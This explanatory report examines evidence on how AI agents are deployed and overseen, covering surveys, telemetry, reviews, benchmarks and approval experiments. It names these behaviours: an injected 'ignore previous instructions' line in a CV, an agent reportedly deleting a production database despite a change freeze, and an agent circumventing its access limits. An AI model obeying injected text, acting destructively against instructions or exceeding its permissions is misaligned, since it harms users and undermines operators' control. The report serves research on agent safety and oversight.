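# How AI agents are run in practice: evidence from surveys, usage data, audits and incident reports

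## Kinds of evidence about AI agents in use

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent with a terminal, a mailbox or a database login can also run code, send messages and change records. Companies use agents to write and repair software, prepare insurance approvals, help customer-service staff and diagnose faults in computer systems. Six kinds of source provide published evidence on how these companies supervise their agents, what access they grant and how often something goes wrong. The sources differ a good deal in what they can show.

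### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

NIST, the US standards agency, published an official definition in January 2026. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The notice covers only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots and systems that only look up documents before answering.

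*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configuration of four parts: the model, the software around it (the "harness"), the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. Two agents may run on the same model but have different access, one with a read-only login and the other with an administrator's password. A finding about "the model" is therefore usually a finding about one configuration, and it may not apply to others.

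A tool call is one action by an agent through a tool, such as one shell command or one request to another program. The Model Context Protocol (2024), an open specification for connecting models to outside software, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can decide by itself which tool to use and when. The model only emits a request, which the surrounding application carries out. AG-UI's *Tool calls*, part of a draft specification for the link between agents and applications, summarizes this as "the agent proposes, the application disposes". A person or a checking program can refuse the action before the application executes it, and software can log it. Much of the evidence about agents originates at this stage.

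Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, to make it act against its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This can work because a language model processes its whole input as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's data. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

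Some sources define prompt injection more broadly. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, covers any case in which a user's prompt changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. This includes a user persuading their own chatbot to break its rules, so counts of "prompt injection" from different sources may not be comparable.

### Prototype, pilot, production

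*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents, using a questionnaire with usable definitions of the stages of use. A prototype is a working early version that its builders hope to turn into a product. A pilot is deployed to a controlled group of users or environments for evaluation or a phased release. An agent is in production when its intended users work with it in a live setting.

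Pan and colleagues use "deployed" for both pilots and production systems. That choice is defensible, but it means a single percentage can include both an internal trial with twenty volunteers and a service with a million daily users.

### Operational and laboratory evidence

Operational evidence is data from agents doing work for real users, with real consequences. Laboratory evidence comes from benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), simulations and staged tests. Because researchers set the tasks, they can run the same one a hundred times, change a single condition and know the right answer in advance. But laboratory tests leave out most of what makes an agent dangerous at work. Zhu and Cai list live permissions, changing interfaces and incidents that emerge over long periods among the things benchmark papers usually miss. Operational data include all of these, but conditions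 are not held constant, and often nobody can tell what would have happened without the agent.

Some evidence is mixed, such as staged experiments with real users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The testers worked through approval prompts, which are requests that a person allow one action before the agent carries it out. According to the passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes from the article, a clearly dangerous command replaced one prompt partway through each session, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The experiment recorded real people's decisions, but the stakes probably weren't real, since a paid tester has less to lose than an engineer whose own database is at risk.

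Tests on live systems are the other mixed case, because they are done for research but can have consequences outside it. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports, found no documented harm to a customer and lists the event as a demonstration. It reserves the term "realized harm" for consequences that a real party suffered. Some tests do affect bystanders, though. In another research demonstration in the catalogue, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

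### Six sources and one deleted table

Suppose an engineer at an online retailer asks a coding agent to clear out old test data. With no attacker involved, the agent connects to the wrong database and deletes the customer table. The retailer restores the table from the previous night's backup but loses one day of new registrations. Kumar and colleagues note a similar case from July 2025, in which an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

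**Practitioner surveys.** Universities, consultancies and software vendors ask people who build or manage agents how they do it. The answers can show what teams say about their own set-up, such as how many steps an agent may take alone, who checks the output and which data it can read. Surveys are weak evidence about failures. Someone who knows of a failure would have to receive the questionnaire, find a question about incidents in it and be willing to admit to one. Even then, the survey would count a lost database table the same way as a trivial mishap.

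Respondent selection is a persistent problem for surveys. Pan and colleagues recruited through agent-building events and professional networks, and told respondents with several systems to pick one, suggesting the most familiar or the most developed. This biases the sample towards projects that went well. Every question was also optional, so some percentages are based on a few dozen answers. Commercial surveys can have a further bias, since a firm that sells access controls benefits from finding that access is poorly controlled. Pan and colleagues also criticize industry reports for typically lacking transparency about their methods.

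**Product telemetry** is the data a product collects automatically as people use it, and usually only the vendor can see all of it. Its strength is scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the company's public API. A separate Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is roughly 1.7 sessions per person over seven months, yet the same analysis reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week on the tool studied. The sessions must therefore be a sample, and any conclusions depend on how Anthropic selected them.

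If the retailer's agent were a product of this kind, its telemetry would very likely include the command that deleted the table, and perhaps the engineer's approval of it. But programmers routinely delete tables, and the command looks the same whichever database it runs on. An analyst would probably count the task as completed unless the engineer expressed distress in the same session. The vendor also decides which measures of its own product to compute and which to publish.

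**Controlled experiments**, run by academic groups, AI developers and government institutes, are the best source for establishing cause. Researchers can include an approval prompt in half the runs, omit it from the rest and compare the results. An experiment would never capture the retailer's accident itself, but researchers could build a replica, with a test database and a production database under similar names, and run the agent against it 200 times. The share of runs with a deletion would be the failure rate for that agent, those instructions and that replica.

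Researchers build such replicas to study what interests them, which has tended to be attackers. Kumar and colleagues reviewed InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases, and found that every case relies on prompt injection, so the benchmark doesn't cover an agent that wrecks a database without being attacked. Other tests are single demonstrations that something can happen. Zhu and Cai argue that demonstrating a capability does not establish how often it succeeds, and the same limit applies to demonstrating a weakness.

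**Incident catalogues.** Compilers gather public reports of failures, merge duplicates and label each event. A catalogue can prove that a type of failure has occurred and suggest how it happened. But its contents depend on what people choose to publish, and the retailer has good reason to keep quiet because the backup worked and customers noticed little. It would have even less to report if the application had blocked the command. Near misses like that, where a person or a safeguard catches a failure before it does harm, rarely become public, so catalogues under-represent safeguards that work.

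The contents of a registry also depend partly on who publishes most. One research site supplied the largest block of records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, and the compilers disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Older fields have had the same problem. NASA warns that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system, which Kumar and colleagues cite as a model, cannot show how often any type of event happens overall.

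**Post-mortems.** A post-mortem is a published account of an incident, its causes and what changed afterwards, usually written by the company that ran the agent or the vendor that built it. It is by far the best kind of evidence for how an incident happened. A good post-mortem at the retailer would give the exact instruction, explain why the agent could access a login for production data, and say how long the restoration took. But it would cover one case, chosen because it went badly, and would reveal little about the thousands of sessions in which the agent used the right database. Because customers and lawyers will also read it, the writer may find it easier to blame a missing safeguard that the company has since added than to admit that someone decided to skip review because it was slow. An outside investigator has less reason to soften the account but may see only what the company provides.

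**Audits.** In an audit, an outside party such as an accounting firm, a specialist evaluator or a regulator is given access to a company or system and examines it against stated criteria. An audit can establish whether a control existed and worked at the time of the examination, but only for the material examined. An auditor with the retailer's database logs and backup records could find the deleted table even if nobody had announced the deletion, while one who only read policy documents and interviewed managers could certify the retailer without learning of it. The audited company often pays for the audit and has a say in its scope, and some auditors also sell fixes for the problems they find.

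### Denominators and selection

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times the failure could have happened. Most public evidence about agents lacks that second number, the denominator. Suppose customers of a popular agent report ten deleted tables in a year, over a million sessions, and customers of a small rival report two, over 2,000 sessions. The rival has fewer reported deletions, but its rate per session is a hundred times higher (1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 100,000).

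An incident rate also depends on what you count. Suppose agents run 500 sessions of 40 tool calls each, and in one session an agent deletes data from the production database. The rate is 1 in 500 sessions, or 1 in 20,000 tool calls. If only ten of the sessions had a login that could alter that database, the rate is 1 in 10 among sessions where the deletion was possible. All three figures are correct, and a vendor might prefer the second because it is the lowest, but an engineer about to give an agent a production password needs the third.

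Experiments with few runs can also mislead, because they often miss rare failures. An agent that deletes the table in 10% of runs would have about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a deletion. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 97%. Serious accidents at work may well be that rare, so their absence from a small experiment is weak evidence that they won't happen.

Selection distorts the figures even when the reports are counted carefully. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies that run coding agents for a year, 20 lose a database table and five of those say so publicly. Meanwhile, security researchers publish 15 demonstrations that an agent could be made to delete one. A catalogue of all these reports would have 20 entries, five of them (25%) involving real harm, although only 2% of the companies were harmed. If the researchers published 30 more demonstrations, the catalogue's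 figure would drop to 10% without agents becoming any safer. Kumar and colleagues likewise attribute their own headline share, 81 harmful events among 336 records (24%), to the make-up of their collection.

Only three of the six sources could give a usable rate for accidents like the retailer's. Telemetry could do so if the vendor had some way to tell a mistaken deletion from an intended one. An experiment could give a rate for its replica. An audit could give one if the auditor drew sessions at random and checked each against what the engineer had wanted. A survey gives at best the share of respondents who remember and admit an incident, not the share of sessions that had one. Catalogues and post-mortems describe cases but do not give a rate. A worldwide rate would also require knowing the total amount of agent activity, which is unclear even to governments. In its January 2026 notice, NIST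 asked the public whether agents were widely deployed on the open internet and how anyone could track the volume of their traffic.

Before relying on a finding about agents, readers need to know who measured it, what they measured, how large the sample was, and what interest they had in the result. Anthropic ran the approval experiment through a vendor it hired, with 1,053 paid testers who each faced one planted command per session. It had an interest in the result because it was recommending a permission feature of its own.

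## How much of the evidence comes from real use

Very little of the published research on AI agents comes from agents doing real work. Three reviews from 2026 sorted studies by how the agents were tested, one in healthcare, one in projects for social good, and one in the running of computer networks and IT systems. In healthcare and social good, about one study in twenty had an agent at work in its intended setting. The share is higher in IT operations, but it is based on only 13 systems.

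### Three reviews and their counts

For *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues searched five databases, including PubMed and Google Scholar, for papers that combine terms for agents, language models and medicine. The last search, on 21 October 2025, brought the total to 1,106 records. They removed duplicates, examined 682 articles more closely and kept 223 studies, including preprints. They counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of several features, such as steps that depend on earlier results, use of outside tools, memory between steps, or several roles that divide the work. This definition is looser than NIST's, because it would include a group of models that debates a diagnosis without changing anything outside the group.

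The team distinguished five settings. Benchmarks use standard datasets or exam-style questions, and simulations use artificial patients or hospitals. Retrospective studies run the agent on stored records of real patients, too late to affect their care. In pilots, staff use the agent in a limited part of their work under close supervision. Prospective studies follow a protocol fixed in advance, with real patients whose care the agent's output may affect. Only the six pilots and six prospective studies are operational evidence, and together they make up 5.4% of the 223 studies.

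That percentage is approximate because the five counts add up to 183, which leaves at least 40 studies without a category. A few papers also appear under two headings, including one of the pilots and one of the prospective studies. Dividing by 183 instead would raise the share to 6.6%. Either way, benchmarks and simulations outnumber live studies by almost twelve to one.

Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, reviewed research on agents for purposes such as disaster response, public health and public administration. They searched four academic search tools using queries based on the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, and kept 112 of 177 candidates, published between 2015 and 2026. Five of the 112 (4.5%) are field studies.

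GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each labelled every paper from its title and abstract alone, and one of the three researchers labelled 50 papers by hand. The team used the hand labels for those 50 and a model's label for the other 62. On the type of evaluation, the researcher and GPT-4o agreed for 74% of the 50 papers. Agreement on the other 62 may well be higher, since the team deliberately picked many of the 50 because the two models disagreed on them. But there are so few field studies that two wrong labels could move their share to 2.7% or 6.3%.

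Nemkova and colleagues also give a much higher figure of 25%, which counts the 28 papers that report "any real-world deployment or small-scale test". Of these, 23 are small-scale tests, including studies with recruited participants, and 5 are field deployments. The rate is no higher in recent work, at 25% for the newer papers, most of them from the period of language-model agents, and 28% for those from before 2023.

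*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), the review of IT operations, has a much wider scope. It covers agents that diagnose outages, draft configuration changes and sometimes apply them. The reviewers searched 16 groups of sources, from academic databases to standards bodies, for work published between January 2020 and 28 August 2026, and included older work where they needed it as a foundation. From 4,886 records they kept 185 as evidence. Most of these cover subjects such as checking network configurations or updating networks safely, and do not study language models. Only 28 directly evaluate a language model on an operational task. Of those, 13 are working systems and the rest are benchmarks, frameworks and safety evaluations.

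The breakdown by setting covers only the 13 systems. Seven of them draw on production reports, production incidents, deployment reports or an operational case. These seven make up 54% of the systems, 25% of the studies of language models and 3.8% of all the records. The 54% figure is the fairest, because some records, such as papers on network theory, would not be expected to include a field trial. It may still overstate live use, since an agent that diagnoses a recorded outage could also be counted under "production incidents".

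| Review | Setting | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 223 healthcare studies | Benchmark | 103 | 46.2% |
| | Simulation | 38 | 17.0% |
| | Retrospective data | 30 | 13.5% |
| | Pilot | 6 | 2.7% |
| | Prospective study | 6 | 2.7% |
| Nemkova and colleagues, 112 social-good papers | Conceptual | 36 | 32.1% |
| | Simulation | 30 | 26.8% |
| | Offline benchmark | 12 | 10.7% |
| | User study | 11 | 9.8% |
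| | Field study | 5 | 4.5% |
| Bilal and colleagues, 13 IT-operations systems | Production material | 7 | 53.8% |
| | Controlled test | 5 | 38.5% |
| | Early live prototype | 1 | 7.7% |

The remaining 18 social-good papers are presumably literature reviews and mixed evaluations, the two other labels in that scheme.

Of the 13 IT operations systems, eight only read data, and six of those have production evidence. The other five can propose or make changes, and only one of them has production evidence. Evidence from real use is therefore scarcest for the agents that could do the most damage. Bilal and colleagues also found no system whose developers had tested the full sequence of proposing a change, having it checked independently, applying it and undoing it.

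### Why the counts cannot be pooled

Combining the three teams' counts gives a percentage that does not describe any real body of research. The 12 live healthcare studies, 5 field studies and 7 production-based systems make up 24 of the 520 items the teams kept, or 4.6%. If the denominator for IT operations is the 13 systems instead of the 185 records, the share is 24 of 348, or 6.9%.

The reviews' categories don't match. Xu's team would class a hospital pilot with a handful of doctors as a pilot, but Nemkova's might class it as a small-scale test. Nemkova's scheme also has no separate category for stored patient records. Some papers may appear in more than one review, because 22 of the social-good papers address the UN's health goal. The reviews also cover different periods, and the social-good collection includes agents that predate today's language models. None of the reviews is about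 software development in general, which is the source of much of the product telemetry on agents.

The reviews also count publications, and companies that run agents have little reason to publish studies of them. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 80% of the agent builders who reported their system's stage in Pan and colleagues' survey had it in a pilot or in production. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) collects five industry figures on production use, which range from 2% to 57% depending on how much use counts as production. Even the lowest figure could include a lot of activity that is never described in a journal.

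Some of the missing evidence probably doesn't exist even inside companies. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products, and 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a model update had improved the product. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The sample is small, but a company with these problems could not publish a good field study even if it wanted to.

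A paper's title does not reliably show whether its results come from real use. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) proposes a method for detecting when an agent strays from its goal. The main result, a cut in average detection time from 12.3 to 5.6 seconds, comes from ten simulated runs with faults that Shukla inserted. Shukla also used two weeks of logs from a working office assistant, but not for this result.

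### Do laboratory results carry over?

To find out whether a laboratory result holds in real use, researchers need to test the same agent on comparable tasks in both settings and measure success the same way. Few studies do all of this.

The AlphaEval benchmark is partly based on real use. Lu and colleagues built its 94 tasks from the needs of seven companies that use agents in their core business, and kept the vague instructions and scattered documents that other benchmarks tend to remove. They ran 14 combinations of model and agent product in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100, which they take as a sign of a substantial gap between research and production. But a low score on new tasks could simply mean that the tasks are harder, and the benchmark did not measure how the same agents performed in the companies'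 live work. The tested models also have newer successors.

For coding agents, the most relevant comparison comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It uses SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a past issue from an open-source project and scores its code change by running tests. According to Solozobov's summary of the study, active maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project's code) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, and the share they would merge was about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. With that gap, if 60 of 100 changes passed the tests, maintainers would accept around 36.

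A change can pass every test and still break something the tests don't cover, or be so convoluted that nobody wants to maintain it. The 24 points measure how much of a maintainer's judgement the automated tests leave out, not how much worse the agent is than a programmer, because maintainers also turn down code written by people. Maintainers may also judge code differently in a study, where they don't have to maintain the code afterwards.

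Tests of customer-service agents often replace the customer with a second language model. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared these simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using retail tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. That figure compares the simulators with each other and does not measure how far they differ from human customers.

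Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They also asked more questions than real customers and were more polite. Agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations predicted agents' results with the first group less accurately. A company serving both groups therefore could not correct its test score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

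Some benchmarks have faults unrelated to how closely they match real use. Caban cites a check of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. Caban suggests that the effects of faults at different stages compound. If the tasks preserve 70% of what a test should measure, the simulated users 80% and the scoring 75%, then 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a heuristic, not a proven theorem, and could not put a number on the scoring stage for any of the benchmarks examined. The formula is a fair reason not to trust a score just because each stage looks tolerable by itself, but it cannot be used to correct the score.

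#### Lamps that were still on

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ran matched scenarios in a smart-home simulator and on real lamps, sensors and other devices. They did not rely on what the devices reported. A camera watched the lamps, and it first had to demonstrate in each session that it could tell on from off. The quantity of interest was the "false clearance" risk:

risk = P(failure on the real device | pass in the simulator).

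All 240 light trials passed in the simulator, but camera footage showed 42 failures (17.5%), each lasting less than a second. In one set of five trials, an agent switched a lamp off and checked it a tenth of a second later. All five passed in the simulator, and the home's software usually gave the same result, but the footage showed the lamp still on every time. When the researchers waited for the lamp to settle, all five passed.

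The 17.5% depends heavily on when the researchers checked, and would have been zero if they had used only the longer waits. The delay hardly matters for a lamp, but it could matter for an agent that switches off a heater, takes the first report as final and moves on to the next task. Other devices reported the wrong state for longer. A television did so for more than two and a half minutes after someone had switched it on by other means, and a door sensor recorded 85 changes of state from 20 physical cycles.

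A second simulator did not help, because it never disagreed with the first on any case that both covered. A small amount of physical measurement did help. The team used calibration trials to estimate how often each type of simulator pass would fail, fixed those estimates, and then predicted failures in a sequence they had not yet measured on physical devices. The predictions beat a simpler baseline in all eleven held-out sessions. These were repeated sessions on one deployment, so they cannot establish that the method works in other people's homes.

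#### Cancer reports with missing fields

In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data from breast cancer*, Hart and Bergamaschi (2026) tested a system that turns pathology reports into database entries. They tried seven models on 864 synthetic cases, some deliberately ambiguous, and then on 90 real reports in which clinical experts had marked 6,651 fields. Accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 99.0% on the synthetic cases. On the real reports, the models correctly extracted between 61.8% and 87.7% of the marked fields, which is 11 to 32 percentage points lower.

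Those two figures use different metrics. Accuracy on the synthetic cases also counts an empty field as correct when the report contains no value, as in 419 of the 864 cases. The figure for real reports is recall, the share of existing values that the model found, because the experts had not marked which fields were absent. Hart and Bergamaschi also give recall for the synthetic cases, under the name "sensitivity", so the two can be compared directly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, falls from 97.8% on synthetic cases to 87.7% on real reports, and the worst, Llama 3.3, from 90.2% to 61.8%. The gap is smaller on this metric but still large, at between 10 and 28 points.

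The seven models rank in the same order on both sets. The synthetic test would therefore have helped a hospital choose a model, but it would have badly misled a hospital deciding whether staff still needed to check the output. Whether the models invented values in the real reports is unknown, since that would also require knowing which fields were absent. The study is retrospective because the reports were stored records. The system follows a fixed sequence of steps to fill in a form, so it has fairly little autonomy for an agent.

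These studies give good reason to expect laboratory scores to be too high, but they don't establish a standard correction. The gaps ranged from zero (for a lamp given time to settle) to 28 points, and tests with simulated customers sometimes gave scores that were too low. Studies that find a large gap may also be more likely to attract attention. More importantly for safety, the studies all measured whether an agent did its job properly, so they don't show whether an agent that avoids destructive actions in a test also avoids them at work.

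### The case for the laboratory

A hospital that skipped laboratory tests and waited for field evidence would put its patients at risk to get it. Nemkova and colleagues criticize how rarely researchers study systems outside the laboratory, but they accept that early systems need controlled evaluation and that premature deployment can cause harm. Zhan and colleagues used lamps partly because nobody can safely test the same failure with a real burner.

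Laboratories are also far more efficient for rare events. The chance of an accident in a given session can be split into two parts:

P(accident) = P(dangerous situation) × P(agent fails | dangerous situation).

Suppose the coding agent that deleted the online retailer's customer table finds a working login for the production database in 1 of every 2,000 sessions, and deletes something important in 10% of those cases. If the retailer runs 20,000 sessions a year, the agent would find the login about ten times and cause about one deletion, too few to judge whether a new version of the agent is any safer. A researcher can put the login in front of the agent 200 times in an afternoon and expect about 20 deletions, enough to estimate the 10% rate to within roughly four percentage points.

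Controlled tests can also isolate a cause. Lu and colleagues tested the same model on the same tasks with different software around it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex, a rival coding agent. Field data could hardly isolate the effect of the software, because companies that choose different products also have different staff, tasks and rules.

Vendors can also run controlled comparisons in live products by giving randomly chosen users a different version of a feature. They could test the wording of a warning this way, but it would be unethical to remove a safeguard from half their customers to see how many lose data, or to send those customers real attacks. Anthropic's approval experiment needed paid testers and planted commands for much the same reason.

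### Which questions belong where

Some safety questions can therefore be studied acceptably only in a laboratory. One is how an agent will respond to an attack that criminals have not yet tried, or to any dangerous situation before the agent is released. Another is how much harm a safeguard prevents, when the only way to find out is to switch it off and let the agent fail. A third is whether an operator can undo a bad network change, since testing this requires somebody to make a bad change on purpose. Recovery is the part of the sequence that Bilal and colleagues found untested.

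The other half of the formula is how often dangerous situations arise, which can be measured only in real use. Suppose the retailer, to save time, puts the production login in a file that its agent often reads. The agent now comes across the login in 1 of every 50 sessions instead of 1 in 2,000. Its behaviour hasn't changed, so laboratory tests would still find a failure rate of 10%, but accidents are now forty times as frequent, at 1 in 500 sessions. No benchmark could have predicted that increase, because it resulted from one company's decision about where to keep a login.

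Evidence from real use is also needed to show how people use an agent after the first few weeks, which instructions they stop writing down, and what they do when the agent is wrong. Researchers can imitate some of this with volunteers, but volunteers don't have six months of habits or their own deadlines. Real use also shows how much damage an accident does, which depends on the company's circumstances. The retailer had a backup, but a company using the same agent without one would have lost everything.

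Researchers also need field evidence to learn what they should test in the laboratory. They can only stage failures they have thought of, and a benchmark of only attacks, such as InjecAgent, will not reveal accidental deletions.

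## How much autonomy deployed agents are given

An agent that has to stop for a person after every few commands has fewer chances to do damage than one that works alone overnight. Published figures on agents' "autonomy" seem to conflict because they measure different things. One source reports a limit of about ten steps, another reports runs of 45 minutes, and a third reports that a model can complete tasks that take people five hours.

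### Capability, permission and running time

Capability is what a model can do without help. METR, for example, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Permission is what the operator lets an agent do before it has to stop. It may depend on a cap on steps, a read-only login or a required approval. Running time is how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

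The online retailer's coding agent might be able to reorganize the whole customer database. The retailer might let it run ten commands before an engineer has to respond. Typically, an engineer asks it to fix one query, and it finishes after three commands and 40 seconds.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, developers can decide how far an agent with a given set of capabilities acts without its user. The essay defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches it.

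Running time is a poor measure of an agent's autonomy. In a preliminary experiment for *AgentTime* (2026), two coding agents had to re-implement existing programs in a sandbox without internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code was given no more autonomy than GPT-5.5 in Codex, but it ran for 85 minutes on average, compared with 17.5 minutes for GPT-5.5. They passed a similar share of the tests, 65.1% and 60.5% respectively.

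### What builders allow

The best-known figures on what agents are allowed to do come from Pan and colleagues, who ran their survey from 28 July to 29 October 2025. They advertised it at a Berkeley summit on agents, at a practitioners' meetup, in an online course, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. They received 306 valid responses, but only 111 respondents reported what stage their system had reached. The main results cover the 86 systems in production or a pilot.

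The team also interviewed the builders of 20 deployed systems, 14 in production and 6 in pilots. They started with large technology companies in their own professional network and then widened the search. Fifteen of the 20 organizations were mature or late-stage companies. At least three researchers independently coded the notes from each interview.

The paper's four headline percentages come from much smaller groups than 306 or even 86:

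| Finding | Who answered | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before it needs a person | 60 survey respondents | 41 | 68% |
| The team uses an off-the-shelf model without retraining it | 20 interviewed teams | 14 | 70% |
| People check the quality of the output | 31 survey respondents | 23 | 74% |
| The team has no benchmark set | 20 interviewed teams | 15 | 75% |

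For the first finding, respondents chose from a list that ran from "four or fewer" steps to no limit, and 47% chose four or fewer. The 60 respondents were not a random sample, but even if they had been, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Respondents reported how many steps *can* run before the user has to respond, although the paper's summary says that these agents "execute" at most ten. The answers are therefore upper limits, and an agent with a limit of ten may usually stop after three. Respondents also decided for themselves what counts as a "step or cycle". One might count every database query, while another might count a whole stage of the work, containing fifteen queries, as one step.

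The 74% figure for human evaluation could include teams in which nobody approves an agent's actions before it carries them out. Respondents could tick every method that gave them confidence in the quality of their system's output, and the human category also included crowdsourced ratings and red teaming, in which people try to provoke failures. Because respondents could tick several methods, the figure also doesn't establish that these agents "depend primarily" on human evaluation, as the summary says. About half (52%) ticked evaluation by another model, and 39% combined that with human checks.

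The teams in the 70% steer a standard model with written instructions and do not adjust its weights. Some said that retraining takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the model changed. Five teams built their own test sets. The others rely on user feedback, monitoring in production and A/B tests, which give different users different versions.

### Reliability through simple design

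Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up some capability in exchange for control, to make their systems reliable. They define reliability as how likely a system is to run without failing for a given time and under given conditions.

Sixteen of the 20 systems described in the interviews follow a workflow that people laid out in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approvals, always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. The model has some freedom within each stage but cannot change the order or the goal. Only one system explores without such constraints, and it does so in a sandbox, where its code has to pass strict checks.

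Builders also restrict what an agent can access. Six teams limit their agents to reading data, and three keep theirs in sandboxes or simulated environments. One team put a simplified interface between the agent and its production tools. Another gave its agent the same access rights as the user it was working for, but found that the agent could get around these limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

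A little arithmetic shows why a cap on steps can help. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs an error, then

P(no error in *n* steps) = *p*ⁿ.

If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step without an error (*p* = 0.99), it completes 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the formula underestimates their success on long runs, but it overestimates their success when one early misunderstanding spoils everything that follows. In both cases, a person who checks the work after ten steps can stop an error from spreading.

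None of this shows that simple agents are more reliable. Pan and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that "the best agents are deliberately simple", but they did not measure how often any of the agents failed. Their survey shows that systems in research or at the prototype stage may run more steps than deployed ones. Teams may well tighten the limits before release, but the survey compared different systems, and simple ones may just reach production sooner because they do easier jobs.

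The evidence that reliability is the builders' main worry is limited. In a ranking of difficulties, 11 of 29 respondents (38%) put "core technical performance" first, but that category covers speed, scale and computing costs as well as reliability.

### What has aged since 2025

The paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, but its interviews took place between April and November 2025. The teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, all now several releases old. The step counts are probably the most outdated figures, since a team that limited its agent to ten steps because the model lost track after fifteen now has less reason to keep that limit. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

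Teams would have other reasons for caution even with newer models. The builders of the insurance agent learn of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the team would still learn of them late. Companies in regulated fields also lack public data for tests and have spent months collecting and labelling their own.

The survey may also miss the most independent agents in use, because it went to people who build agents, often for one company's insurance claims or customer service. A programmer who lets an off-the-shelf coding agent work through the night had no reason to answer, since they didn't build the agent.

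### How long Claude Code runs

Anthropic's February 2026 study directly measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, runs. Anthropic could follow whole sessions because Claude Code is its own product, and it based some of the analysis on about 500,000 sessions. The study measured running time by turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks the user something or is interrupted.

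The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Only the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. At four turns a session, a turn above the 99.9th percentile would occur about once in 250 sessions.

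A turn can be short because the task is small, even when the user trusts the agent. A one-line change takes seconds however much freedom the agent has. Software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said they usually delegated small tasks when working on production software for businesses, and that these took between "a few dozen seconds" and a minute. One reported runs of 20 to 25 minutes for prototypes, and one advanced user reported runs of 15 to 20 minutes.

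#### More automatic approval, more interruptions

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

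Anthropic sees this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the beginners and the experienced users are partly different people. The comparison covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

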